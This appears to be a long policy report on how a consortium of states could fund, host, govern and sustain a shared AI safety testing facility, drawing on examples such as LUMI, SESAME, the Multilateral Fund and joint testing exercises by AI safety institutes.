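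LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, cost just over €200 million to buy and run. The EU paid about half, Finland about a quarter and the other countries in the consortium the remaining quarter. Finland offered a former paper mill with cheap hydroelectric power, and the machine's waste heat warms homes in the town. The consortium countries divide their half of the computing time according to what each paid.

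| | ESS | LUMI |
|---|---|---|
| Total | about €1.84bn to build (2013 prices) | just over €200m to buy and run |
| Host's share | Sweden 35%, Denmark 12.5% | Finland about 25% |
| What the host offered besides money | site in Lund, data centre in Copenhagen | old paper mill, cheap power |
| Who gets time | scientists, mainly on the merit of their proposals | half through EuroHPC, half by national contribution |

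Allocating machine time in proportion to payment is easy to audit and gives states a reason to pay more, but it gives the poorest members the least time. State H pays 0.4% of the consortium's dues, which would buy it about 36 hours a year on the whole machine, so a consortium that wants H's fraud tests done properly cannot use this rule alone.

All ASEAN members, by contrast, can use the bloc's shared computing facility. Its speed is 4.2 petaflops, a measure of calculations per second. LUMI's is about 380, which makes it about 90 times as fast if both figures measure speed in the same way. The ASEAN machine might still run open models for testing, but the leaders' statement describes it as a research resource and does not link it to the safety network.

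### Who runs the secretariat

A secretariat is the permanent staff who prepare meetings, keep the accounts and carry out decisions. Members can move it from state to state, leave it with one government, or set it up as a separate organisation.

| Model | Who employs the staff | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating | each host in turn | no state keeps control for long | staff and records get lost in every move |
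| Fixed national | one government | quick and cheap to start | one minister can redirect or close it |
| Intergovernmental | the organisation | staff owe their duty to all members | slow to set up, and needs a treaty and immunities |

ASEAN changes its chair every year. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) reports that the Philippines handed the chair to Singapore for 2027 at the November summit. Rotation spreads influence, but each chair brings its own priorities. Malaysia made the safety network a priority as chair in 2025, while the Philippines concentrated on AI for small businesses. Tech for Good Institute's *Malaysia's role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia* urged Malaysia to keep championing the network after its term. Rotation can also give the chair to a state the others do not want in charge. Myanmar was due to chair ASEAN in 2026, but after the 2021 coup the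 other leaders gave its turn to the Philippines.

A secure laboratory can't move every year. If the consortium moved it every four years and each new site cost $4 million to fit out, the moves would add $1 million a year, or 5% of the budget, not counting the cost of replacing specialists who resigned at each move. The members can instead keep the laboratory in one place and rotate the board's chair and meetings.

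A fixed national secretariat is the fastest to start because it can use an existing ministry's payroll, buildings and lawyers. Malaysia's plan seems closest to this model, although Malaysia has not said publicly who would employ the staff. The weakness is that the staff may answer to one government, as they do at the British and American institutes.

Interest in an intergovernmental body has grown. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN that countries need common rules and testing standards, and potentially a new institution to manage AI risks, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). An intergovernmental body offers the best protection against its host, but it can't be set up until there is a treaty.

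ESS is a European Research Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that EU law has offered since 2009. It gives a shared facility legal personality in every EU country and exemption from certain taxes, without a separate treaty for each project. States outside the EU's legal system have no equivalent, so the consortium would need a short agreement of its own. D's science ministry could employ the staff at first, for a fixed term of three years, and transfer them to an independent body when the treaty takes effect. If the treaty failed, the members would have to vote again to keep the arrangement, so that the temporary host did not become permanent by default.

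### The proposed African institute

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), Segun, Adams and colleagues proposed an African AI Safety Institute as part of a five-point plan. They also want tests in more than 25 African languages, an early warning system, and a yearly forum at the African Union level. They argue that African countries face particular dangers, such as faked videos in elections, and have little influence over the global debate. The paper's summary of the plan doesn't specify a host country or a budget.

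At the example consortium's price of $250,000 a year for each language, 25 language sets alone would cost $6.25 million a year, almost a third of the consortium's whole budget. Some costs would be lower in Africa. The institute could also start with five languages, but 55 governments would need to agree on which five.

Addis Ababa is an obvious site. The African Union and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention have their headquarters there, and almost every member has an embassy. But AI engineers are harder to find there than diplomats, and the dispute over the African Union headquarters' computers would make some members want their own cables. Kenya already has experienced testers, and Kigali, Cape Town and Accra also have AI research communities. An institute could put its small secretariat near the African Union and its testers where the engineers live, though it would then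 need a lease and visa promises for each site.

### Signs of a bad host

Promises of money are the easiest to check, and a bid with a line in this year's budget is stronger than one that says the government "will provide" a building. Southeast Asia has several examples of promised centres that were delayed. ASEAN members agreed in 2002 to set up a centre to fight smoke from forest fires, and in May 2026 their leaders were still waiting for it to be fully operational in Indonesia. They were also waiting for a centre on climate change in Brunei and one on disease outbreaks, for which Japan had promised $50 million in 2020. Health ministers had decided in 2022 to divide the disease centre between Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam.

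ASEAN also has hosts that have kept their commitments. The Philippines hosts a working biodiversity centre, and Singapore and Thailand host cybersecurity training centres. A state's record with earlier centres is public, so the consortium can examine it before the vote. It can also ask the chosen host to put the first year's contribution, $2 million in D's case, into an account that the other members control. If D failed to provide the building by the agreed date, the facility would use the money to rent one.

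A host's visa record is harder to judge from outside, because governments rarely publish refusals by type of visitor. The members can run a trial in which each of the eight states sends three testers to a two-week exercise in every bidding country, and count how many visas arrive on time. If D takes four months to issue a visa to a tester from G, or refuses, the members will find out for little more than the cost of airfare. A change of government could still spoil a good record, so the agreement needs its deadline and penalty.

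Prestige can lead states to choose the wrong site, because the facility depends on people who can choose where they work. When the European Medicines Agency had to leave London, it warned that it would keep fewer than 30% of its staff in some of the candidate cities. EU ministers' vote was tied between Amsterdam and Milan, and they chose Amsterdam, which staff had favoured, by drawing lots.

The consortium can estimate the cost of a poor location. D's free building is worth $2 million a year, and the payroll is $9 million. If testers demanded 22% more pay to work in D, the extra salaries would cancel out the value of the building. If they demanded 30% more, choosing D would cost the members $700,000 a year more than renting offices somewhere the testers want to live. The members should survey the specialists they hope to hire before opening the bids. They should also keep the runner-up's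 offer valid for at least a year in case the winner's parliament rejects the agreement.

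## Giving poorer members a say in what is tested

State H can join the facility, pay its $83,000 and get its tester through D's border on time, and still have no influence on the tests. By then, the larger members may have chosen which dangers to test for, written the scoring rules and booked the computers. Paying for H's airfare or training does not change that. The Network's joint tests are the best evidence of how this happens, because ten governments tried to share the work and published reports on who did what.

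### Two kinds of authority

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of power over a test. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to test it, and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, money and model access that the test needs. In the phishing example, the people who choose the tasks and write the grading criteria have design authority. Whoever owns the sandbox's computers and pays for access to the agent has infrastructure authority.

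Design authority also has two levels. A state with framework authority sets the rules, including what counts as harm, while one with only content authority adds tasks or languages under rules that others set. H might write ten excellent fraud tasks, but if A's rules count a half-finished fraud as a pass, the results will not measure what H cares about.

The study names the four possible combinations:

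| | Controls the infrastructure | Does not control it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the design | constrained independence | dependent innovation |
| Does not control the design | execution without design | extractive collaboration |

### Twelve African projects

To see how often each combination occurs, Adan and colleagues searched for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded every project separately from public documents and resolved disagreements through discussion. They also rated the African participants' independence as none, minimal, partial or high. An independent team can choose what to test, publish the results and keep going without anyone's permission.

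Four projects were extractive collaborations. In one, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans, while researchers in Spain designed the model and did all the analysis. The model ran on a single ordinary graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware did not keep the hospitals out of the analysis.

Five projects were examples of dependent innovation. Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, designed a test called Uhura and translated its questions into six African languages. It then ran the test partly with free credits from OpenAI, whose models it was testing. Another Masakhane project, IrokoBench, used five short-term sources of money and computing.

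The other three cases were classed as constrained independence, and two of them achieved high independence on small budgets. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition using about 20 hours of high-end processor time, paid for by a foundation. A group of South African universities studied tweets in five languages without outside funding, using their own computers, volunteers and some paid cloud services. The third, the South African company Lelapa AI, used free Microsoft credits and was rated only partially independent.

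### Who ran the joint tests

A shortage of money could explain the African pattern, so the researchers also coded the joint exercises of the Network, whose members are mostly rich. They made one record for each institute in each exercise, 29 in all because the United States missed the third. The report on the first exercise names only its three leaders, so seven records are blank. The table shows how many times each institute had each role.

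| Institute | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Institutes also ran models in all eight records where they led an exercise or part of one, but in only five of the other 14 records that show a role.

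Kenya's part in the design grew. In the second exercise, early in 2025, Singapore ran every test in ten languages on its Moonshot software, and Kenyan staff graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. For the third, on agents, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, about 6% of the 156 tasks in each language, and the simulated tools for them. Singapore ran those too, and no document shows Kenya running a model in any exercise. Kenya was the only one of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the third exercise's design, without leading it, that ran no tests.

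Canada's position was similar. Its staff translated, graded and wrote analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, but there is no record of Canada running a model. Canada is rich, so national income cannot be the whole explanation.

One good reason to let a single institute run all the tests is that it avoids small differences in method that can change a result. Another is confidentiality. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that Britain and the United States should share their testing software by default but not access to unreleased models, because leaks could help rivals and damage developers' trust in the institutes. But the second exercise used Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, which anyone can download, so confidentiality does not explain why Kenya did not run them.

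The third exercise also showed why it matters who controls the scoring. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models' grades with those of human graders. One model disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. In most categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The automated graders were usually too lenient, for example classing a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. A government that relied on such grades would probably think an agent was safer than it was.

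Scarce training data and translation mistakes are likelier causes of these errors than unequal authority, which Adan and colleagues do not claim was the cause. In the second exercise, the automated scorer did worst in Japanese, disagreeing with people 18.9% of the time, although Japan was one of the leaders. Unequal authority matters more for correcting the errors, because the Kenyan graders could spot a bad score in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring instructions.

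### How far to trust the study

The records come from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. They also conflict in places. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a leader of the third exercise, while Seah and colleagues list only Singapore and the UK. The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models and could not, or preferred to specialise. Two of the three exercises are also among the twelve African projects, so the two sets of evidence overlap.

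A deeper problem is that part of the link between infrastructure and independence follows from the definitions, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a team without infrastructure cannot rate high. They also report as a finding that design authority alone never raised a project above partial independence. But they define "partial" as controlling the design while depending on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw, so that result was almost certain too. They count a foundation grant as the team's own infrastructure but not company credits, although a foundation can also decline to renew its support. The record of who did which jobs does not depend on these definitions, and it is the most useful part of the study.

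Some researchers think the main problem is funding rather than control. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in ten years. They blame a lack of funding, because skills develop where somebody pays for audits. Their organisation, Eticas, sells audits and would benefit from more funding, but the argument is plausible. It is also compatible with the case for control, since Sunbird's grant paid for work that Sunbird had designed. The consortium's smaller members need both funding and the power to choose what it is spent on.

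### Votes that do not follow money

The simplest way to separate votes from money is to give each member one vote, as the UN General Assembly does. In the example consortium, State H would have as much say as State A. But D, E, F, G and H could outvote A, B and C while paying only a quarter of the dues. Votes in proportion to dues would instead give H too little say, because its 0.4% would affect the outcome only if two of the three largest payers voted against all the other members.

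The Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer or warm the climate, avoids both faults. It was set up under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, which originally gave large users of the chemicals extra weight. According to EUR-Lex's *Montreal Protocol*, changing a production limit required the support of two-thirds of the voting countries, which also had to account for two-thirds of consumption. The Fund's committee instead balances two groups.

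The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* gives seven seats on the committee to developing countries, which can receive money, and seven to the other countries. The two groups take turns chairing the committee, switching each year. Members try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group.

When all 14 members vote, a two-thirds majority is ten votes. If the seven paying states and three receiving states voted for a proposal, it would have ten votes but still fail, because three is not a majority of the seven receiving states. Any four members of either group can therefore block a decision. Besides deciding on individual grants, the committee sets the criteria for projects, plans the budget and nominates the head of the Fund's staff. The Fund also pays the travel costs of developing countries'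 members so that they can attend and vote.

The consortium could apply the same rule to its yearly testing programme. A, B, C and D, which pay more than an equal share, would form one group, and E, F, G and H the other. A programme would need at least three of the four votes in each group.

| Rule | Smallest share of dues that can pass a programme | Smallest share that can block one |
|---|---|---|
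| Votes in proportion to dues | just over 50% | 50% |
| One member, one vote | 25% (D to H) | 8.3% (E to H) |
| Two groups | 70% | 1.25% (G and H) |

The two-group rule risks deadlock, since G and H could hold up everything while paying 1.25% of the dues. The agreement should therefore say that last year's programme continues until the members approve a new one. It should also let the director order an urgent test without a vote, and it should bar members from voting on whether a result is correct.

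### Will the large payers leave?

A state that pays most of the cost but is outvoted may stop paying. The United States, which has one of 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, has withheld UN dues. The Multilateral Fund is a better test of the two-group rule, and no payer is publicly known to have left it over a lost vote.

This is weak evidence, because the ozone treaty's members hardly ever vote. In July 2026 they faced a possible vote over a seat on a different committee. According to a meeting record from the Ozone Secretariat, a vote would have been their first failure to reach consensus in 40 years. The voting rule probably matters most during negotiations, because each group knows the other can block a decision.

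The payers have applied quieter pressure over the size of the Fund, which all the treaty's members agree on every three years.

| Period | Total | New contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | $540 million | $475 million |
| 2024–2026 | just under $1 billion | – |
| 2027–2029 | $695 million | $360 million |

The first row comes from IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022), the second from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023) and the last from the Ozone Secretariat. An expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), but they got little more than half of the lower figure.

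At the November 2025 talks, the United States repeatedly said the 2024–2026 sum had been too high and the committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of it, according to EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*. The American argument had some basis, because the new total includes $335 million of unspent money, so the cut is not clear proof that payers were punishing the Fund for its voting rule. It does show that an equal say over how to spend the money gives poorer states no control over the amount.

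The consortium's dues are compulsory, which gives its smaller members more protection. Its budget could rise with the agreed index of costs, and any other change could require the same two-group vote. This would prevent the smaller states, E, F, G and H, from voting themselves a larger facility at the expense of A, B, C and D. It would also prevent the large payers from using a budget vote to shrink the facility after losing an argument about tests.

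B and C, which pay as much as A despite having much smaller economies, are more likely than A to leave. Any rule that gives computing time to H takes some from B and C, so the members need to know how much those two would lose.

### Dividing the computing time

Suppose the consortium's $5 million computing budget buys 1,000,000 hours of processor time. If the members divide the hours by contribution alone, roughly as EuroHPC's funders do, member H gets 4,167 hours because it pays 0.4167% of the dues.

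The members could instead split a fraction e of the time equally and the rest in proportion to their dues. With eight members, one that pays a share s of the dues gets 1,000,000 × (e/8 + (1 − e) × s) hours. The table uses the shares under the 25% ceiling and compares e = 0 with e = 0.5.

| State | By contribution alone | Half split equally | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | 250,000 | 187,500 | −62,500 |
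| D | 166,667 | 145,833 | −20,833 |
| E | 50,000 | 87,500 | +37,500 |
| F | 20,833 | 72,917 | +52,083 |
| G | 8,333 | 66,667 | +58,333 |
| H | 4,167 | 64,583 | +60,417 |

H gets more than 15 times as many hours, and A loses a quarter of its own. A's loss is worth $312,500, about 6% of what it pays. H's side of the bargain is harder to defend, and A's legislature may well question it, because H's hours are worth about $323,000, nearly four times its dues.

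H can do very little with 4,167 hours of processor time a year. Suppose a test in H's language has 200 tasks, testers attempt each one five times, and each attempt takes two hours. Testing one model then takes 2,000 hours. H could test two models a year if time were allocated only by contribution, but 32 if half the time were split equally among members, which is probably more than it needs.

The facility must also run the tests that every member wants. It could reserve 600,000 hours for this common programme and divide the other 400,000 by the half-equal rule. H would get 25,833 hours, enough to test about a dozen models. A would get 75,000 hours instead of 100,000, a loss worth $125,000, or 2.5% of its dues. That is a small price for a test of fraud in H's language, which might also warn A's banks about a new kind of scam.

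Hours give H infrastructure authority only if H can use them itself. Adan and colleagues recommend that participants get direct access to models and computing on written, multi-year terms, and not only access through the leader's platform. H's testers should therefore have their own account on the facility's computers and start their own runs. For confidential models, they could start these runs inside the secure building. Hours that H has not booked by the start of each quarter could go back to the common pool, so that machines do not sit idle.

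### Protected money and the right to publish

Computing time is useless without people to write the tasks. The members could protect the $250,000 a year budgeted for test sets in each language, so that the board could not cut or redirect it without the consent of the state concerned. H could then employ one tester at $180,000 and spend the other $70,000 on translators and on people who know how local fraud works. Unlike an earmarked gift, a protected budget line gives every member the same amount, however much that member pays in.

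Each member should also lead at least one family of tests and decide how it is scored, as Adan and colleagues propose. H might lead the tests for mobile-money fraud. Its testers would compare automated grades with human ones in every language and use the automated grades only where the two disagree on, say, fewer than 10% of tasks. In the 2025 agent exercise, they disagreed on at least 10% of tasks in every language, so for now people would have to grade the tests.

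H may not want to spend its line on the leading models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard complain that AI safety institutes ignore the systems governments already use. They describe an audit of a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for welfare risk but in practice detected poverty. H's most urgent question may be whether to trust a system like that. A government could also use a protected line for its own interests, for example to find out which chatbots criticise its ministers. A panel of outside testers could reject such proposals, and proposals with poor methods, but it should have no power to reject a topic as unimportant.

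The auditors finished their report on the children's system in March 2020, but nobody has released it. Eticas has done three full audits of AI systems in Latin America, and two remain unpublished. The consortium's members should therefore agree on the right to publish before anyone knows the results. Any member could publish the findings of a test it led after giving the facility 30 days' notice. The facility could remove only details that would help an attacker or reveal a developer's secrets, and would have to give its reasons in writing. If it did not answer in time, the member could publish.

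H's government might also want to suppress a finding about its own welfare system, so the facility should be able to publish a summary if a member has not done so within six months. Each member should keep copies of the tasks and software it helped to build, with the right to use them elsewhere. H could then repeat its fraud test on the next model even if the board had moved on to other subjects.

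## Keeping the facility alive when a payer leaves

State A could leave the consortium if the others outvoted it too often. The facility might then close, shrink, or keep its offices open while testing almost nothing. Researchers have counted how often each of these outcomes happens to international organisations and studied which kinds last.

### How often international bodies die

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traces 561 bodies that states founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had died, at an average age of 23. Of those, 47 died within ten years of their founding.

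Of the bodies counted as dead, 61 had their work taken over by a successor, and 40 merged with or were absorbed by another organisation. The other 110, a fifth of all the bodies founded, ended without handing on their work. Members dissolved 58 of these, 48 gradually stopped operating, and the treaties of the remaining four expired.

The study found that technical and scientific bodies had about a 40% lower risk of ending than economic ones, and when they did end, a successor or a merged body often continued their work. Among regional bodies, 41% ended, compared with 28% of global ones. Each additional member was associated with about a 3% lower risk, though this may partly be because successful bodies attract members. The risk was highest in a body's first 30 years.

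The example consortium is technical, which helps it, but it is new and has only eight members. The closest match in the study may be a small secretariat founded in 1902 to standardise the names of drugs. The secretariat had nine members when the First World War cut its funding and kept its delegates from travelling, and its work soon stopped. The bodies that survived that war had 14 members on average, twice the average for those that didn't.

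Some organisations keep operating without achieving much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) classifies 70 organisations that promote free trade among their members as alive, "zombie" or dead in each year from 1948 to 2013. An organisation was alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded with one another as much as their wealth, distance and shared languages would predict. It was a zombie if it still operated but its members traded less than that, and dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations omitted it or called it inactive. Counted across all the years, about 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

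Trade is a blunt measure, because two neighbours may trade little for reasons outside a secretariat's control. A testing facility could use a better one, such as the number of new models it has tested in the past year. It would be a zombie organization if it still paid its rent and held board meetings but tested no new models.

In Gray's data, organisations were more often alive when their staff could act without asking the members at every step, and when they were based in cities where people wanted to live. Gray measured a city's appeal by the hardship allowance that the US State Department pays its staff there, which was zero in Brussels, 25% in Jakarta and 50% in Freetown.

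Staff size matters too. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, compared 150 bodies and found that those with more than 50 staff had between a tenth and a quarter of the smaller ones' risk of dying, depending on the statistical model. Governments also invest more in bodies they mean to keep, so a large staff may partly reflect their commitment. The consortium plans to employ exactly 50 people. The risk doesn't change abruptly at that number, but deep staff cuts would put the facility firmly in the higher-risk group.

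A facility that does little for a period has not necessarily failed. In the policy brief *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) replaces the three categories with life, stagnation, change and decline, and argues that a nearly dormant body can preserve its legal authority and know-how cheaply. The body that coordinated Marshall Plan aid in Europe produced less and less after the aid ended in the 1950s, but its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, which now compares and advises on economic policy. A dormant testing facility would keep a treaty that eight parliaments had taken years to approve, though its test sets would go out of date much sooner than the treaty.

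### When an important member leaves

International organizations usually survive the loss of a member. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) examined 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014 and found no general link between withdrawals and an organization's death, even when several members left at once. In 40% of cases, the state that left later rejoined. Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003, when it was short of foreign currency and its dues were $550,000 a year, and rejoined once its finances had improved.

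The danger depends on which member leaves. A founding member's exit raised an organisation's risk of death about fivefold. Of the 51 organisations that lost an economically powerful member (one in the top fifth of the world's economies or among the organisation's three largest), 44 survived. State A is both a founder and the consortium's largest economy, so the first finding suggests its exit would endanger the consortium, while the second suggests the consortium could survive it.

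Neither finding proves that the exit decided the outcome. The United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, did not sign its new treaty in 1982. The council, which tried to keep tin prices up, closed in 1990. But new technology had already reduced demand for tin, and that would have caused the council to fail whoever its members were.

The closest parallel to A's departure is the American exit from UNIDO at the end of 1996, which removed a quarter of the budget. A would take the same share from a facility funded entirely by dues under the 25% ceiling. UNIDO cut staff and reorganised. Britain and Germany stayed because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised large extra gifts. UNIDO survived but did less work, and it had far more members to fall back on than the seven that would remain in the consortium.

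A large member's market also gives the consortium leverage over developers. Australia mined 30% of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, and the association of bauxite producers collapsed after Australia announced its departure in 1991. If A left the consortium, developers that refused to cooperate with the testers would risk losing a market only half as large.

### SESAME: late money and donated machines

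The survival statistics show little about how a shared laboratory copes from year to year. Case histories are more informative, but most well-documented cases are survivors, because a laboratory that is still open has a website, an archive and staff who answer questions. A feature that the survivors share may have been just as common among the bodies that failed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni makes the same criticism of research on NATO, which seldom compares it with alliances that broke up.

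SESAME, the shared laboratory in Jordan, is one of the survivors. It is a synchrotron, a ring in which fast electrons give off intense X-rays that scientists use to study materials. According to ESRF, the European synchrotron in Grenoble, SESAME's members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey. Iran has no diplomatic relations with Israel, nor Cyprus with Turkey. In 2010 assassins in Tehran killed two Iranian physicists who had worked with the project. Iran blamed Israel, but both countries remained members.

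SESAME's members agreed to fund the yearly budget, and Jordan promised $12 million for construction, according to CERN Courier. Germany donated a used synchrotron. That gift allowed SESAME to become an intergovernmental organisation in 2004, and parts of the old machine now feed electrons into the main ring, according to *President of the Federal Republic of Germany visits SESAME laboratory* (2026).

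The members then ran out of money to finish the ring. Lucibella, writing for the American Physical Society, put the gap at $35 million. Israel offered $1 million a year for five years if four other members also contributed. In March 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each agreed to give $5 million. The pledges encouraged the European Union to add €5 million for magnets. EUbusiness reported that the EU also meant this money to reassure the members so that they would pay their own shares. Iran has not managed to pay what it pledged.

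Israel's offer resembles the rule that the consortium's agreement should take effect only once A, B, C and D have all joined. Such a condition reassures a cautious payer, but if the members had applied it strictly, SESAME could have lost other members' money as well when Iran's payment did not arrive.

SESAME opened on 16 May 2017, more than 14 years after groundbreaking, and Physics Today's *SESAME opens as a scientific beacon in the Middle East* (2017) warned that it still faced challenges. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, two of the nine founding members that CERN Courier named, are no longer listed as members, and Cyprus has joined. Germany announced in November 2025 that it would apply for associate membership, according to Cogeril's *Germany to become Associate Member of SESAME* (2025).

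Outside donors paid mostly for equipment, which a laboratory buys once and keeps. Later, the EU also paid for a solar plant that cut the electricity bill. An AI testing facility has to pay most of its costs every month, so it could not wait 14 years for its members to find the money.

### Laboratories that outlived their community

Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda inherited joint research stations from British rule. Researchers there studied crops and animal diseases at Muguga near Nairobi, freshwater fish at Jinja, viruses at Entebbe and pesticides at Arusha. From 1967 the stations belonged to the East African Community, which the three states funded largely from the customs duties and taxes they collected, with some British aid.

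The quarrels that destroyed the Community had little to do with science. After Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, refused to meet him, so the three presidents stopped holding meetings. Kenya and Tanzania also fought over the shared railways and airline. In 1977 the three states failed to approve a budget for the year beginning in July, and the Community collapsed.

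Each state kept the stations on its own soil. The virus laboratory became the Uganda Virus Research Institute, which still exists, and Kenya absorbed the work at Muguga into its national institutes. The states lost what they had shared, including staff from the other two countries and studies that followed a disease or a fish stock across borders. In 1994 the three had to found a new organisation to manage the fisheries of Lake Victoria.

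Dividing the Community's property took until 1984. A mediator helped the three states agree that Kenya would take 42% of the assets, Tanzania 32% and Uganda 26%. The East African Development Bank survived the collapse better than the laboratories did. It had its own capital and could keep lending, and it received its own charter in 1980.

If the consortium collapsed in the same way, D would keep the building, the computers and probably most of the staff. The members can prevent the worst of this by giving the facility its own legal personality and bank account and storing copies of its tools in other states.

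### Living with arrears

The Regional Centre for Mapping of Resources for Development (RCMRD) in Nairobi has had chronic problems with unpaid dues from its member states, of which there are about 20. African governments founded it in 1975, with support from the UN Economic Commission for Africa, to train surveyors and make maps. It has survived by selling training and surveying services and by running projects for donors. In 2008 it became the base for a programme in which NASA and the US aid agency USAID turned satellite data into information on crops, floods and forests.

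This has kept skilled people in Nairobi for half a century, which many better-funded centres have not managed. But it also gives outside funders much of the control over what they work on. A testing facility in the same position would test whatever its donors were worried about.

Arrears are easier to manage when they are public. IHO's *Outstanding Contributions* (2026) lists every debt to the International Hydrographic Organization, which sets standards for sea charts, down to the cent. At the end of March 2026 its members owed about €655,000, including €74,611 from Russia and €8,290 from Kenya. It lists suspended members separately. The consortium could publish a similar page every month at almost no cost, which would let a legislator in B ask why the government had not paid.

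### A mixed budget

The earlier plan for the consortium relied on $20 million of dues and treated the levy and gifts as extras. That remains the safest plan if the members will pay for it. Suppose, in this invented example, that the finance ministries will approve only $12 million. The members keep the 25% ceiling and fill the gap from other sources:

| Source | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3 each |
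| D | 2 |
| E | 0.6 |
| F | 0.25 |
| G | 0.1 |
| H | 0.05 |
| Levy on developers | 5 |
| Gifts | 2 |
| Host's payment towards premises (D) | 1 |
| Total | 20 |

The gifts stay within the cap of 10% of the budget, and the levy is a fixed total. The table below shows what the facility would have left if some of this money stopped.

| Event | Income ($ million) |
|---|---|
| A leaves | 17 |
| The levy stops | 15 |
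| A leaves and the levy stops | 12 |
| A leaves, and the levy and gifts stop | 10 |

An income of $12 million would cover the full staff at $9 million, the premises at $2 million and $1 million of computing, with nothing left for new test sets or model fees. The testers could run open models for a fifth of the planned hours, on last year's tasks. That is tolerable for a few months, but after two years the facility would barely function, with 50 skilled people and little for them to do. A better long-run plan would keep 30 posts at $5.4 million and spend $2 million on premises, $2.5 million on computing and $2.1 million on everything else.

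The two shocks are also linked, because A's tax office collects the levy and half of the sales on which developers pay it are in A. If A left and the rate stayed at 0.15%, the levy would fall to $2.5 million and total income to $14.5 million. To keep raising $5 million from the levy, the remaining members would have to double the rate and find another collector. The agreement should name B's tax office as the reserve collector from the start.

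Relying on dues alone would leave the facility more exposed to A's departure and put more strain on the members who stayed. Suppose again that each state's benefit follows its GDP, that the levy and gifts continue in full, and that the remaining members do not raise their dues. The last column shows how much benefit each dollar of testing must produce for C to break even.

| Budget of $20 million | Income after A leaves ($ million) | C's break-even benefit per dollar |
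|---|---|---|
| Dues only, no ceiling | 10 | $2.00 |
| Dues only, 25% ceiling | 15 | $2.22 |
| Mixed | 17 | $1.18 |

The ceiling preserves $5 million of income but makes C's position worse, because C was already paying part of what A would otherwise have owed. In the lower-return case, where a dollar of testing produces $1.80 of benefit, C would lose money by staying under either dues-only budget. C might follow A out, and D, which has the same figures, might follow C. Under the mixed budget, C would still gain by staying.

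The mixed budget is also vulnerable, because eight million dollars a year would depend on developers' sales, donors' goodwill and the host. A court could stop the levy in a day, while a member that leaves properly gives a year's notice.

### How large a reserve

The members can size the reserve by pricing three events that it should be able to cover.

- **Late payment.** If A, B and C all pay in October instead of January, the facility has $11 million from its other sources and spends $15 million by the end of September. It needs $4 million to bridge the gap. With dues alone, under the ceiling, it would need $10 million.
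- **A sudden double loss.** If A stops paying without notice and the levy stops too, the facility loses $8 million a year. A reserve of $6 million would keep the full programme going for nine months, while the board decided what to cut.
- **Closure.** Six months' pay for 50 staff costs $4.5 million, and six months of secure premises cost $1 million, which makes $5.5 million.

A reserve of $6 million, or a little over three and a half months of spending, would cover any one of these but not two together.

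The facility can build most of its reserve from the salaries it saves while posts are unfilled. If it employed on average only half of its planned staff in the first year, it would save $4.5 million. Setting aside $500,000 a year for the next three years would bring the reserve to $6 million. The members should agree to this before the facility opens, because finance ministries will otherwise want the unspent money back.

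A reserve can also hide a problem, as the climate panel's savings have done. The consortium's rules could let the director use the reserve only when a payment doesn't arrive, and require members to refill it within three years. The rules should also forbid the board from using it to lower anyone's dues.

### Rules for leaving

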